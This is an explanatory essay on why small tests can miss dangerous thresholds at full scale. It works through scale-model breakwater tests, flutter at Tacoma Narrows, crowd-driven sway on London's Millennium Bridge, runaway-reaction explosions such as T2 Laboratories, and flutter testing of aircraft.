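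They concluded from all seven series that scale effects change the maximum wave height by less than 2 percent if the Reynolds number is at least 300,000 and the Weber number at least 5,000. Above these values, called limiting criteria, testers can ignore the mismatch. For these waves, the criteria correspond to a water depth of about 20 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, the Reynolds number is only about 103,000 and the Weber number about 1,300.

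Limiting criteria work because some results stop changing once a flow is turbulent enough. Heller (2016) calls this Reynolds number invariance and discusses where it fails. A test can then be useful without matching the full-size Reynolds number, as long as both values lie in the range where the result no longer changes. But in a scale series, the largest model stands in for the full-size structure, and the series alone can't establish that this model is free of scale effects.

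The limits also depend on what is being measured. Heller lists a water depth of 2 centimetres as enough to keep surface tension from noticeably affecting how a wave travels, provided the waves are not too short, but testers need waves more than 50 centimetres high to measure the force of a wave breaking on a slope. A rule that gives only a scale, such as "no smaller than 1:50", can mislead. For example, halving the size of a landslide test visibly changed the air in the water, but a half-size model of a 10-metre-wide river would probably give the right flow.

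Engineers calibrate a scale model by checking it against an event at full size. In 1958 a landslide in Lituya Bay, Alaska, sent a wave up the opposite shore that destroyed the forest to a height of 524 metres. In 2001 researchers reproduced that height satisfactorily at a scale of 1:675, in 18 centimetres of water. A match like this makes the scale model more credible for other landslides, as long as the same forces dominate. The designers of Sines had no comparable breakwater to check their model against.

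Neither method guarantees that two laboratories will agree. Reis and colleagues compare tests of the repaired Sines breakwater at LNEC and in the Netherlands, with the same cross-section, water level and wave period. For 14-metre waves, LNEC measured almost three times as much water coming over the top as the Dutch laboratory did. The scales, 1:85 and 1:78, were too close for size to be a likely explanation, so the cause was probably a difference in how the laboratories made the waves, built the models or collected the water.

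Breakage needs a different remedy, because using a larger tank and model reduces the error only gradually. Even at 1:10, model blocks made of the original concrete would be ten times too strong. Testers would have to find a suitably weak material or calculate the stresses separately, and Heller doubts that tests of flexible structures can always avoid significant scale effects. At Sines the engineers changed the armour, and most of the rebuilt breakwater carries solid concrete cubes of about 90 tonnes, which rely on weight more than on interlocking and have no narrow middle that could snap.

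## Tacoma Narrows and the Millennium Bridge

The wave tests for Sines left out the strength of the blocks. The designers of two bridges left out a feedback, in which the movement of the deck changes the force that is moving it. That force came from the wind on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which collapsed in 1940, and from people walking on London's Millennium Bridge, which closed two days after it opened in 2000.

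### Four months of warning at Tacoma

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened on 1 July 1940. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, but the deck was only 39 feet wide and the solid steel girders along its edges were 8 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, the consulting engineer behind the design, relied on a theory in which the cables of a long suspension bridge resist much of the load, so a slim deck is enough. The designers treated wind as a steady sideways push, and by that calculation the bridge could withstand a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it.

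The Tacoma Narrows deck rose and fell in waves from the start, even in moderate winds, whereas a steady push should have bent it slightly and held it there. Local people nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. Engineers tried to restrain it with cables and buffers, without much success. Because the waves did no serious damage for four months, it was easy to think of the bridge as uncomfortable but safe.

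On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist, with one edge rising as the other fell. UNLV's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* puts the greatest difference in height between the edges at 9 metres. A chunk of concrete fell at 11 in the morning, and the centre span collapsed soon after.

### How flutter works

Physics textbooks long gave the Tacoma Narrows collapse as an example of resonance, in which small pushes at a structure's natural frequency build up a large motion, as when a parent pushes a swing in time. Wind does shed whirls of air, called vortices, at a regular rate from a deck like this one. But Billah and Scanlan rejected the resonance explanation in their 1991 paper, *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*. According to the American Institute of Physics article *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, they attributed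 the failure to the wind amplifying the deck's twisting. The article also cites Bernard Feldman, who concluded in 2003 that the amount of twisting showed no resonance as the wind speed changed. Resonance would have made the deck twist strongly near one wind speed and less at higher or lower speeds.

The timing is also wrong for resonance. By the usual rule for vortex shedding, a deck 8 feet deep in a 42 mph wind sheds vortices slightly less than once per second, but the Tacoma deck took about five seconds to twist one way and back.

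Engineers call what happened torsional flutter. It begins when a small disturbance tilts the deck. The tilted deck meets the wind at a different angle, which changes the pressure above and below it. The airflow takes a moment to adjust, so the changed force is out of step with the tilt. On a deck shaped like Tacoma's, part of that force pushes in the direction the deck is already turning, which adds energy to the motion. A larger twist changes the air forces more, which adds still more energy.

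Damping works against this. Friction in the joints and materials of a bridge removes energy whenever it moves, and the faster it moves, the stronger the resisting force. In the simplified treatment from MIT OpenCourseWare, the angle of twist θ obeys an equation of this form:

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here θ′ is the speed of twisting, θ″ is its acceleration, ω is the deck's natural frequency, and b is the damping. The air force in the direction of motion has strength a, which depends on the wind speed. The solution is an oscillation whose peaks change in proportion to e^(kt), where k = (a − b)/2 and t is time. Any twist dies away if b is larger than a, because k is then negative, and grows exponentially if a is larger. The critical wind speed is the speed at which a and b are equal.

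As an invented example, suppose a is 0.02 per second less than b. A twist of 1 degree then shrinks to half a degree in 69 seconds. If a slightly stronger wind makes a greater than b by the same amount, the same 1-degree twist doubles every 69 seconds and would pass 30 degrees in under six minutes. Other effects slow the growth once the motion is large, according to the MIT notes, but at Tacoma they did not stop it in time. The twist can grow even in a perfectly steady wind, because the deck's own motion sets the timing of the air forces.

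### Farquharson's scale models

While the deck was galloping, F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, was testing a scale model of the whole bridge and a larger model of a short section of deck. He completed the first round of tests on 2 November 1940, five days before the collapse. The tests suggested that the solid girders were causing the problem by blocking the wind, and he proposed either cutting holes in them or covering them with curved fairings to smooth the airflow. The section model reportedly also twisted in some of the tests, and he thought such a motion would destroy the real bridge. The authorities were still arranging to fit the fairings when the bridge twisted and collapsed.

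The tests gave a correct warning and required no new technology. The engineers could have tested a scale model in a wind tunnel before anyone ordered the steel, but a designer who thinks of wind as a steady load has no reason to test a model that can move.

A small model can reproduce flutter because the forces scale well. The main dimensionless ratio to match is the wind speed divided by the product of the deck's width and its twisting frequency. For Tacoma, that was 18.8 metres per second divided by 11.9 metres and by 0.2 cycles per second, or about 7.9. A 1:50 model has a deck 24 centimetres wide. If its springs and weights make it twist 1.4 times a second, a wind of 2.7 metres per second produces the same ratio. The builder also has to match the deck's damping and its mass relative to the air's. The model's Reynolds number is far too low, but this matters less than it does for a ship's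 hull, because the air breaks away at the sharp edges of the girders at any scale. After the collapse, Farquharson reproduced the destructive twisting in a wind tunnel, and wind-tunnel tests became standard for long suspension bridges. Aircraft designers already knew that flutter could endanger wings and tails.

### Opening day in London

The Millennium Bridge crosses the Thames in three spans of 81, 144 and 108 metres. It is a suspension bridge, but its cables rise only 2.3 metres over the centre span, so it looks like a thin blade from the side. The engineering firm Arup designed it with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. Two of Arup's engineers described what followed in *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, published in Ingenia.

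Up to 100,000 people crossed the bridge on 10 June 2000, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When large groups were walking, the deck swayed from side to side so much that many people struggled to keep their balance and held on to the balustrades. The centre span moved about 70 millimetres from its resting position. The swaying died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The vertical movements, which designers normally worried about, were within the limits that Arup had predicted.

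A person walking pushes down on the ground with each step and also slightly sideways, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. The sideways push is about a tenth of the vertical one. Designers had assumed that in a crowd the sideways pushes would come at random times and mostly cancel out.

### Counting walkers on the north span

Arup first measured people walking on moving platforms in laboratories at Imperial College and Southampton University. Its engineers also decided that only a crowd on the bridge would properly reproduce the conditions, and in July 2000 they began testing there with 100 people.

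In a later test, Arup added walkers to the north span in steps. Large sway began at around 160 walkers. Within about a minute of passing that number, the sway had reached 20 millimetres and was still growing, so Arup stopped the test for safety. In *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005) used the results to build a mathematical model of the crowd.

The measurements showed that, on average, each person pushed the deck in the direction it was already moving, with a force proportional to the deck's speed. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) concluded that the bridge's novel design was not the cause, and that the same swaying could happen on any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) if enough people walked on it.

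The rule makes each walker a negative damper. Damping resists the deck's motion with a force proportional to its speed, and walkers assist the motion with a force that is also proportional to its speed, so the two can be subtracted. The sway grows once the crowd's contribution is the larger. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give the critical number as

N = 4πcfM / (μk)

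The numerator measures the bridge's own damping. It combines the damping ratio c (damping as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent any oscillation), the frequency f, and the modal mass M, which is roughly the mass that takes part in the sway. In the denominator, k is the force per walker for each metre per second of deck speed. The factor μ, usually 0.5, accounts for walkers near the ends of a span feeling less movement than those in the middle.

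For the north span, Strogatz and colleagues use a damping ratio of 0.0075, a frequency of 1.03 Hz and a modal mass of 113,000 kilograms. Low and Burnton, who both worked for Arup, suggest 300 newtons per metre per second for k. The numerator is then about 10,970 and the denominator is 150, which gives a critical number of 73 pedestrians, less than half the number found in the test.

Part of the gap may come from the damping, for which published values differ widely:

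| Damping ratio | Where the value comes from | Critical number, with k = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | Strogatz and colleagues, north span | 73 |
| About 1% | Arup's first measurements of the bridge | 98 |
| About 2% | A later simulation of the north span | 195 |

Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reported the figure of 1 percent within three weeks of the opening. The value of k is also uncertain. Low and Burnton gave it a provisional value of 300 for every frequency below 1.3 Hz, but a threshold of 160 with damping of 0.75 percent would imply a k of only 137. The formula probably has the right form, but a designer who used it before construction could easily have been wrong by a factor of two. Low and Burnton also warn that designers are unlikely to know a bridge's natural damping with much confidence.

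### Did the walkers fall into step?

Arup's rule describes how hard people push but doesn't explain why. Arup's engineers thought that a slight sway begins when some people happen to step in time with each other, and that others then find it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck. As more people fall into step, their combined push grows and the sway increases.

Strogatz and colleagues turned this into equations. Each walker has a natural pace, and a swaying deck shifts the timing of that walker's steps at a rate proportional to the size of the sway. Below a certain crowd size, the steps stay scattered and the deck stays still. Above it, the people whose natural pace is closest to the deck's frequency lock on to it and drive it. The critical number is

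N = 4cK / (πGCP)

K is the stiffness of the span (4.73 million kilograms per second squared), G is the greatest sideways force from one walker (30 newtons), and C measures how readily people adjust their steps. P measures how many walkers naturally step at close to the bridge's frequency. With a C of 16 and a P of about 0.63, the formula gives 148.

That is close to 160, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because Strogatz and colleagues chose C to fit Arup's test. They had no independent measurement of how people adjust their steps, and they call this part of the model "much more tentative" than the rest. They attribute the remaining difference to Arup adding people faster than the sway could respond. The model does better on things they did not fit directly. It gives a typical sway of 20 millimetres, growth over tens of seconds, and a force nearly proportional to the deck's speed, all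 roughly as Arup observed. In their simulation, though, the sway took two to three times as long to build up as it did on the bridge.

The centre span's swaying is harder to explain with this theory. People take about two steps a second, so their sideways push repeats about once a second, which matches the north span's 1.03 Hz. Strogatz and colleagues assume that walkers' natural frequencies are spread around this value with a standard deviation of only 0.1 Hz. The centre span's slowest sway was at 0.49 Hz, about five standard deviations away, so almost nobody would have synchronised with it. Yet Ingenia reports that this span swayed more often than the north one.

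*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) argues that people don't need to walk in step for the bridge to sway. If two people put a foot down at the same moment on a still deck, one pushing left and the other pushing right, the pushes cancel. If the deck moves left under them, the leg pushing right becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the leg pushing left leans further and pushes more. The result is a small net push to the left, the direction the deck is already moving. Across a large crowd walking at random, these net pushes add up to negative damping.

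The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested something similar four days after the bridge opened. He compared the walkers to people standing up in a small boat, whose efforts to keep their balance make it rock more.

Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker on a span like the north one, adding them one at a time. Walkers of the first kind could not change the timing of their steps, those of the second could change it slightly, and those of the third had a strong tendency to fall into step. In all three simulations, the sway began to grow rapidly when the total damping fell below zero. When walkers fell into step, they did so after the sway had begun.

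Belykh and colleagues also reviewed reports from almost 30 bridges and found little evidence of people walking in step. The most definite estimate was that 20 percent of a crowd on a Japanese bridge walked in time with its motion. Their best evidence against it comes from the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, where one of them recorded the movement as crowds came home from a balloon festival. The bridge swayed in two ways at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz, and neither frequency matched the average walking pace. A well-known video of the Millennium Bridge's opening day shows people rocking together, but Belykh and colleagues point out that it shows heads and shoulders rather than feet. People struggling for balance on the same moving deck would rock together even if their steps didn't match.

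Their explanation also has a weak point, which is that it depends on how people place their feet. In their calculations, a walker who places each foot according to the body's speed relative to the ground adds energy to the bridge, while one who uses speed relative to the deck removes it. Laboratory experiments with virtual reality provide some evidence that people walk the first way, but it is limited. Still, their explanation accounts for sway at low frequencies, which the other theory cannot, and it allows for people falling into step later and making the sway worse. It seems the better explanation of how the sway began. Engineers have not settled the question, and *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still attributes the London sway to synchronised walking.

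The disagreement matters for design. If a bridge sways dangerously only when people fall into step, it is safe as long as its frequency is far from theirs. Belykh and colleagues call designing on that basis potentially dangerous, because the walkers in their model can produce negative damping at any frequency in the range they studied.

### The dampers

Arup could design a repair without settling the question because its measurements showed how much energy the walkers put in. It considered stiffening the bridge to raise every sideways frequency above 1.3 Hz. The centre span's frequency would have had to nearly triple. Because frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, the span would have needed about nine times its stiffness, and more to offset the weight of the added steel.

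Arup chose to add damping instead. It fitted 37 viscous dampers, mostly under the deck, which work like a car's shock absorbers by forcing fluid through small openings. The viscous dampers raised the damping on the centre span from around 1 percent of critical to more than 20 percent. Arup also added weights on springs, called tuned mass dampers, as a precaution against vertical movement. It tried a few dampers on the bridge before fitting the rest, and they performed as it had calculated.

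The engineers had to choose how big a crowd to design for. On opening day, the density peaked at 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre. Luckily, Arup's tests showed that above about 1.8, people are packed too tightly to walk normally and push less on the bridge. Arup designed for 2 per square metre, so even a much larger crowd should not overwhelm the dampers. In January 2002, Arup had about 2,000 volunteers walk across the repaired bridge, which reopened the next month.

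### Earlier bridges that swayed

The effect had occurred many times before June 2000, when the trade press described it as previously unrecognised. In 1975 a crowd of demonstrators set the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge with an ordinary box-girder structure, swaying at about 0.7 Hz, and somebody filmed it. Belykh and colleagues list other cases at Erlach in Germany (reported in 1972), Chester (1977), the Golden Gate (1987) and Birmingham (1990), and a Japanese study of the Toda Park Bridge appeared in 1993.

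Arup's engineers say these cases had not been widely published, so practising bridge designers did not know about them. The few descriptions in print also gave no figures for the force, so a designer who found one couldn't have calculated whether a new bridge was at risk. Low and Burnton say the publicity from London reminded people of the earlier cases. The cases also looked unrelated, since they involved different types of bridge and unusual events such as protests and anniversaries. Someone would have had to collect them to notice that the bridges each had a low sideways frequency and a large crowd.

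### Why a small test shows so little

Both bridges had a threshold, but the one at Tacoma Narrows was much easier to reach in testing. In a wind tunnel, an engineer can raise the wind speed until a scale model flutters, even if this takes a stronger wind than the real bridge will ever meet. Nobody can build 1:50 models of people that balance and step as real people do. Researchers later reproduced the Millennium Bridge's sway with people on a large platform hung from cables, but only because they had learned from the bridge what to look for. Before that, the obvious way to find the effect was to send several hundred people across a finished bridge.

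A smaller crowd would have been misleading. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* explains that the net damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers. If the north span starts with 0.75 percent damping and reaches zero at 160 people, a small sway behaves as follows:

| Walkers | Net damping | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | Halves every 14 seconds |
| 80 | 0.38% | Halves every 29 seconds |
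| 120 | 0.19% | Halves every 57 seconds |
| 150 | 0.05% | Halves every 4 minutes |
| 160 | 0 | Neither grows nor fades |
| 170 | −0.05% | Doubles every 4 minutes |
| 200 | −0.19% | Doubles every 57 seconds |

An engineer who measured only the size of the sway would see very little at 80 people, and might reasonably conclude that 160 would produce about twice as much. At 80 people, the engineer could detect the danger only by pushing the deck and timing how long the movement takes to fade, which would show that half the damping had gone. Plotting damping against the number of walkers and extending the line to zero damping would give a fair estimate of the critical number without reaching it. But the engineer would have to suspect already that walkers reduce damping, and in 1999 hardly any bridge designer did.

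Years of ordinary use are no better as a test. Arup's engineers warn that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds does not show how it will behave at the critical number. Even a test with enough people can miss the effect. Low and Burnton report that when Arup put more than the critical number on the Millennium Bridge, the sway did not always start at once and seemed to need a trigger, perhaps a gust of wind.

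## The T2 Laboratories explosion and chemical scale-up

Many chemical reactions give off heat, and most reactions go faster as they get hotter. Heat in a reactor can therefore speed up the reaction, which then produces more heat, a feedback like those on the two bridges. Whether the reaction becomes uncontrollable depends on how quickly the reactor can lose heat, and large reactors are much worse at this than small ones.

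### Volume and wall area

A reacting mixture generates heat throughout its volume but loses it mainly through the vessel wall. A 10-cubic-metre reactor holds 10,000 times as much as a 1-litre flask of the same shape, but it is only about 21.5 times as wide and as tall (the cube root of 10,000) and has about 464 times as much wall. Each litre in the reactor therefore has about 1/21.5 as much wall through which to lose heat. If both vessels are cylinders as tall as they are wide, cooled on the side and bottom, the flask has 46 square metres of cooled wall per cubic metre of liquid and the reactor has 2.1.

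Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns small chemical firms about this effect in *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014). A flask can lose heat to the room so fast that the chemist has to keep warming it, so a reaction that seems mild there may need powerful cooling in a large reactor.

### Semenov's two curves

In 1928, the Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov explained runaway reactions by comparing the rate at which a reaction produces heat with the rate at which the vessel wall removes it. Heat production rises roughly exponentially with temperature, and for many reactions it doubles about every 10°C. Heat removal rises linearly, because heat flows out in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

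If the curves cross, the mixture can settle at the lower crossing. If it gets slightly hotter, the wall removes more heat than the reaction produces, and the mixture cools again. Above the upper crossing, the reaction produces more heat than the wall can remove. With less wall area or a warmer coolant, the two crossings move together until they meet, and beyond that point the curves no longer touch. The mixture then has no stable temperature, so it keeps heating up, a process chemists call thermal runaway, until the ingredients run out or the vessel bursts.

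Suppose a hypothetical reaction produces 5 watts of heat per litre at the coolant's temperature, and this output doubles with every 10°C rise. For each degree the mixture is above the coolant's temperature, it loses 14 watts per litre in the flask and 0.65 watts per litre in the reactor.

| Degrees above coolant | Heat produced (W per litre) | Heat removed, flask | Heat removed, reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
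| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 140 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 280 | 13 |
| 40 | 80 | 560 | 26 |

The flask settles less than half a degree above its coolant, but the reactor never settles.

The critical point is easy to calculate. Write the heat produced at x degrees above the coolant as q₀e^(x/b), where b is the rise in temperature that multiplies the rate by e, or about 2.7. The wall removes hx. When the curves just touch, they have the same height and the same slope:

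q₀e^(x/b) = hx and (q₀/b)e^(x/b) = h

Dividing one equation by the other gives x = b, so the mixture can never settle more than b degrees above the coolant. Substituting x = b gives the largest safe q₀, hb/e. For a rate that doubles every 10°C, b is 14.4°C, and the limit is 74 watts per litre in the flask but only 3.4 in the reactor. A reaction that produces 5 watts per litre is far below the flask's limit but above the reactor's.

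### From the flask to the plant

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made an additive for raising the octane rating of petrol. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the company's history. T2's two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had no experience with reactive processes. The chemist took the recipe from old patents, which described the chemistry but generally not its hazards. Between 2000 and 2001 he made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which occasionally needed heating but never cooling. He reported that he saw no extreme heating and that the temperature never passed 193°C.

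In the first step of the recipe, molten sodium reacted with an organic liquid in a solvent called diglyme at about 177°C, giving off hydrogen and heat. For production, T2 bought a used 2,450-gallon reactor (about 9.3 cubic metres). If it had been the same shape as the flask, it would have had about 1/21 as much wall area per litre. A design consultant told T2 that it needed a hazard and operability study, in which a team works systematically through what could go wrong. The CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

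The first full-size batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly during the first step, so T2 added cooling to that step. Batch 5 had a runaway reaction, and Batch 10 also got hotter than expected. These batches were T2's best evidence because they came from the real reactor, and they showed that the flask tests had been a poor guide to cooling. But T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it never isolated the cause. After Batch 11, the engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, at Batch 42, T2 made the batches a third larger. The extra ingredients could release more energy in the same vessel, but the CSB found no record of further analysis.

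### Batch 175

On 19 December 2007, an operator began Batch 175. The procedure was to turn off the heating at about 149°C, let the reaction warm itself, and start the cooling water at about 182°C. This time the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 p.m., the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem. The engineer came back, looked at the reactor, and told a worker he thought there would be a fire. At 1:33 the reactor burst, and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT.

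The explosion killed the engineer, the operator and two other employees. It injured 32 people, 28 of them members of the public at neighbouring businesses, and threw debris up to a mile.

The CSB concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. Its evidence was partly indirect, because investigators relied on survivors' accounts of what the operator had reported and on ruling out other explanations, such as contaminated ingredients. They could not tell which part of the cooling system had failed. The system had no backup, and employees said T2 ran the system's parts until they broke.

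CSB investigators had the recipe tested and found a second reaction, between the sodium and the diglyme, which helps explain why the cooling failure led to such a violent explosion. Above 199°C, this reaction dominated and heated the mixture by as much as 1,300°C per minute. The chemist had stopped 6°C below that temperature and so had not discovered the reaction. Patent literature from 1960 had suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal operating temperature, but the owners were probably unaware of this.

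The reactor had a rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure, but T2 had set it at about 28 bar and sized it for the hydrogen from a normal batch. The CSB calculated that once the second reaction began, a disk of any size at that setting was unlikely to save the reactor. A setting of about 5 bar would probably have prevented the explosion, because the liquid would have boiled off during the first reaction and carried away heat and ingredients.

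The CSB judged that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the danger of a runaway reaction, and that the lack of backup cooling and inadequate pressure relief contributed. T2's ignorance was not unusual. A 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments found that only 11 percent required students to study process safety.

By the day of the explosion, T2 had made 133 batches at the larger size. Those batches were evidence that the process worked with cooling, but they could not show what would happen without it.

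### Testing with the cooling taken away

The CSB found the full force of the second reaction in sealed cells that held only 116 millilitres, about a ninth as much as the chemist's flask. The cells were better tests because they retained the reaction's heat.

An adiabatic calorimeter lets almost no heat enter or leave the sample. It warms the sample in small steps and waits after each one to see whether the temperature rises on its own. If it does, heaters keep the surroundings as hot as the sample to prevent heat loss. The sample then behaves like liquid in the middle of a large tank whose cooling has failed. A good small test reproduces the large system's worst condition, even if the test looks nothing like normal operation. A small test is also the only sensible way to look for this condition, since HSE tells its inspectors in *Chemical reactor safety* that heating an unknown mixture in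 a full-size reactor is clearly unsafe.

The result still depends on which worst-case condition is tested. The CSB first tested open cells, so some of the solvent evaporated and cooled the rest, and the pressure stayed below 7 bar. Sealed cells, which mimic a blocked or undersized vent, burst at more than 100 bar.

Chemists also use a reaction calorimeter, which measures the heat from the intended reaction as it proceeds, so engineers can work out how much cooling the plant will need. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* recommends such measurements even for common reactions that seem harmless on the bench, because some could run away at full scale.

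Engineers then have to judge from the measurements how dangerous the process is. Francis Stoessel, a process-safety specialist, gives an example in TÜV SÜD's *Thermal Process Safety* (2020). Before 1992, a typical safety report might have listed the total heat released by a mixture's decomposition as 500 joules per gram, and the rate of release at the process temperature of 150°C as 10 watts per kilogram. A plant manager could not easily tell from these figures whether the process was dangerous, but two calculations make it clearer.

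The adiabatic temperature rise shows how bad a runaway would be. It is the total heat released divided by the mixture's heat capacity. Lecture notes from Masaryk University (2020) put the heat capacity of organic solvents at around 1.8 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so the rise would be 500/1.8, or about 278°C. The same decomposition in water would cause a rise of only 119°C. (A test cell's own walls soak up some heat, so engineers have to correct for this. If the walls took up half as much heat as the sample, the instrument would show a rise of only 185°C.)

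The time to maximum rate shows how long the staff would have to act. For a rate that grows exponentially with temperature, it is approximately

time = cb/q

where c is the heat capacity, q is the heat output at the start, and b is the same quantity as in Semenov's calculation. If the rate doubles every 10°C, the time is 1,800 × 14.4 / 10, or about 2,600 seconds. The staff would have 43 minutes before the decomposition reached its peak, and much less before it became too fast to stop. At about 100°C they would have 24 hours. Engineers call this temperature TD24 and often use it as a safety limit.

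Stoessel's criticality classes compare TD24 with three other temperatures: the normal process temperature, the highest temperature the intended reaction could reach without cooling, and the equipment's limit, which is usually the temperature at which the mixture boils or the pressure relief opens.

| Class | What happens if the cooling fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | The intended reaction stays below both TD24 and the equipment's limit |
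| 2 | It stays below both, but the limit is above TD24, so boiling would not protect a mixture left hot for too long |
| 3 | It reaches the limit but could not reach TD24 |
| 4 | It could pass TD24, but boiling or venting at the limit should stop it first |
| 5 | It passes TD24 before boiling or venting can stop it |

T2's process looks like class 5, though the CSB did not classify it. The lower rupture disk setting would probably have moved it to class 4, where safety depends on the vent being large enough. Changing the process is often better than relying on the vent. For example, a chemist can feed in one ingredient slowly so that little unreacted material is present if the cooling fails.

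The most dangerous step in a chemical process can be one that seems less hazardous than the main reaction. *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* (2025) assessed each stage of a process for adding nitro groups to a molecule. The nitration had an adiabatic temperature rise of 82°C and a TD24 of 96°C, while the quenching stage that followed had a rise of 197°C and a TD24 of only 38°C.

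### Pilot plants

Companies often build a pilot plant, a small working version of the full plant, before they commit to production. It can reveal problems that a calorimeter would miss, such as poor stirring, blocked pipes or impurities that build up when the plant reuses its solvent. But a pilot plant that runs normally has the same weakness as T2's flask, because the staff see only what happens when the cooling works. Its size is also misleading, because a 10-gallon vessel still has about six times as much wall per litre as one the size of T2's.

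Concept Sciences, a company in Pennsylvania, developed its hydroxylamine process in the laboratory and then built a 10-gallon pilot plant. In February 1999, during production of the first full-size batch, the hydroxylamine exploded and killed five people. The CSB concluded that high concentration and temperature most likely caused the explosion. Safety data sheets already described the danger of high concentrations, but the company had not systematically evaluated it while developing the process.

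### A calorimeter result applied too narrowly

A caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had done the right kind of test, but a 2,500-gallon reactor there still exploded in November 2024, killing two employees and seriously injuring three. The CSB published its final report, *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson*, in May 2026.

A vent valve stuck shut 18 minutes before the explosion, trapping steam that had been carrying heat out of the reactor. The sugar in the mixture began to decompose faster, releasing more heat and large amounts of carbon dioxide. The cooling water could not remove the heat fast enough. The emergency relief valve opened but was only about a quarter of the size needed.

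The factory's owner at the time, D.D. Williamson, had tested the ingredients of one product in a calorimeter in 2012, under a legal settlement that followed an earlier fatal explosion. The temperature and pressure of the sealed sample rose sharply. The company considered this product its most hazardous, so it fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made it and assumed that its other products would not react the same way. When it installed the reactor that later exploded, it copied the relief system of an older reactor that it had never upgraded.

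After the explosion, CSB investigators tested the ingredients of the product in the reactor. The mixture began its main self-heating at 117°C, well below the normal set point of 149°C. Its temperature then rose by 158°C, and its pressure reached 104 bar. The sugar syrup behaved similarly on its own, so the danger was not limited to one recipe.

Copying the larger valves would not have been enough either, because their openings were about 66 square centimetres and the CSB's consultants calculated that this reactor needed at least 108. The CSB told the company to test at least one representative recipe for every type of caramel colouring it makes.

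## Flight testing new aircraft in small steps

T2 tested its real reactor, but it started with production-size batches and carried on after the reaction in one of them went out of control. Test pilots also test the real aircraft, but in envelope expansion they start with the flight conditions in which engineers trust the design most, and they are supposed to stop when a result surprises them.

An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of conditions in which it can fly safely. Engineers usually draw it on a chart of speed against altitude, with further limits on load. Load is the force on the wings in a tight turn or a gust, compared with the force in level flight.

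Before each step outward, engineers predict what the instruments will show. The pilot flies to the new point, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction. If the two agree, the engineers have more reason to trust their prediction for the next point. If they disagree, testing "stops until the results are analyzed and explained", according to a U.S. Naval Test Pilot School manual quoted in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012). A disagreement matters even if the flight was uneventful, because the engineers have misunderstood something about the aircraft and would otherwise base the next step on that misunderstanding.

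### Shaking the aircraft to find flutter

Flutter, the self-feeding oscillation that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, can also tear off an aircraft's wing or tail. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, a NASA paper (Kehoe, 1995), reports that early pilots checked for flutter by flying to maximum speed to see whether it occurred. Von Schlippe ran the first formal flutter test in Germany in 1935. He shook the aircraft at its natural frequencies with a rotating off-centre weight, and recorded how far the structure moved at progressively higher speeds. The movement at a natural frequency is inversely proportional to the damping, so it climbs steeply as the aircraft nears its flutter speed and the damping falls towards zero.

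The Germans used this method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during a test. The probable causes included poor shaking equipment and recording instruments. American testers tried the method on a Cessna AT-8 in 1941, and Kehoe judges from their graph that they narrowly avoided destructive flutter.

Testers now usually measure the damping itself. The pilot holds a steady speed while a device shakes the structure, often a small moving vane on the wingtip. When the shaking stops, engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If one swing reaches 10 millimetres and the next reaches 7.3, the damping g is

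g = ln(10/7.3) / π = 0.10

Testers repeat this at each speed and for each way the structure can vibrate. The F-14 fighter needed 489 frequency sweeps before they had cleared its basic envelope.

A test flight without flutter is weak evidence that an aircraft is stable unless the testers disturbed it hard enough. In one test in the 1950s, the pilot disturbed the tail fin with sharp rudder movements without causing flutter, but small rockets then set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a Transavia PL12/T-400 showed no flutter in tests that relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence, but its rudder and tail boom later oscillated violently in rough weather.

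### The 15 percent margin

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a large airliner or business jet in normal condition must be free of flutter up to 15 percent beyond its design dive speed, an upper limit designers use that is well above normal cruising speed. Air forces grow with the square of speed, so the margin covers forces about 32 percent higher. Rules from the 1940s used a 20 percent margin, or 44 percent more force, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024).

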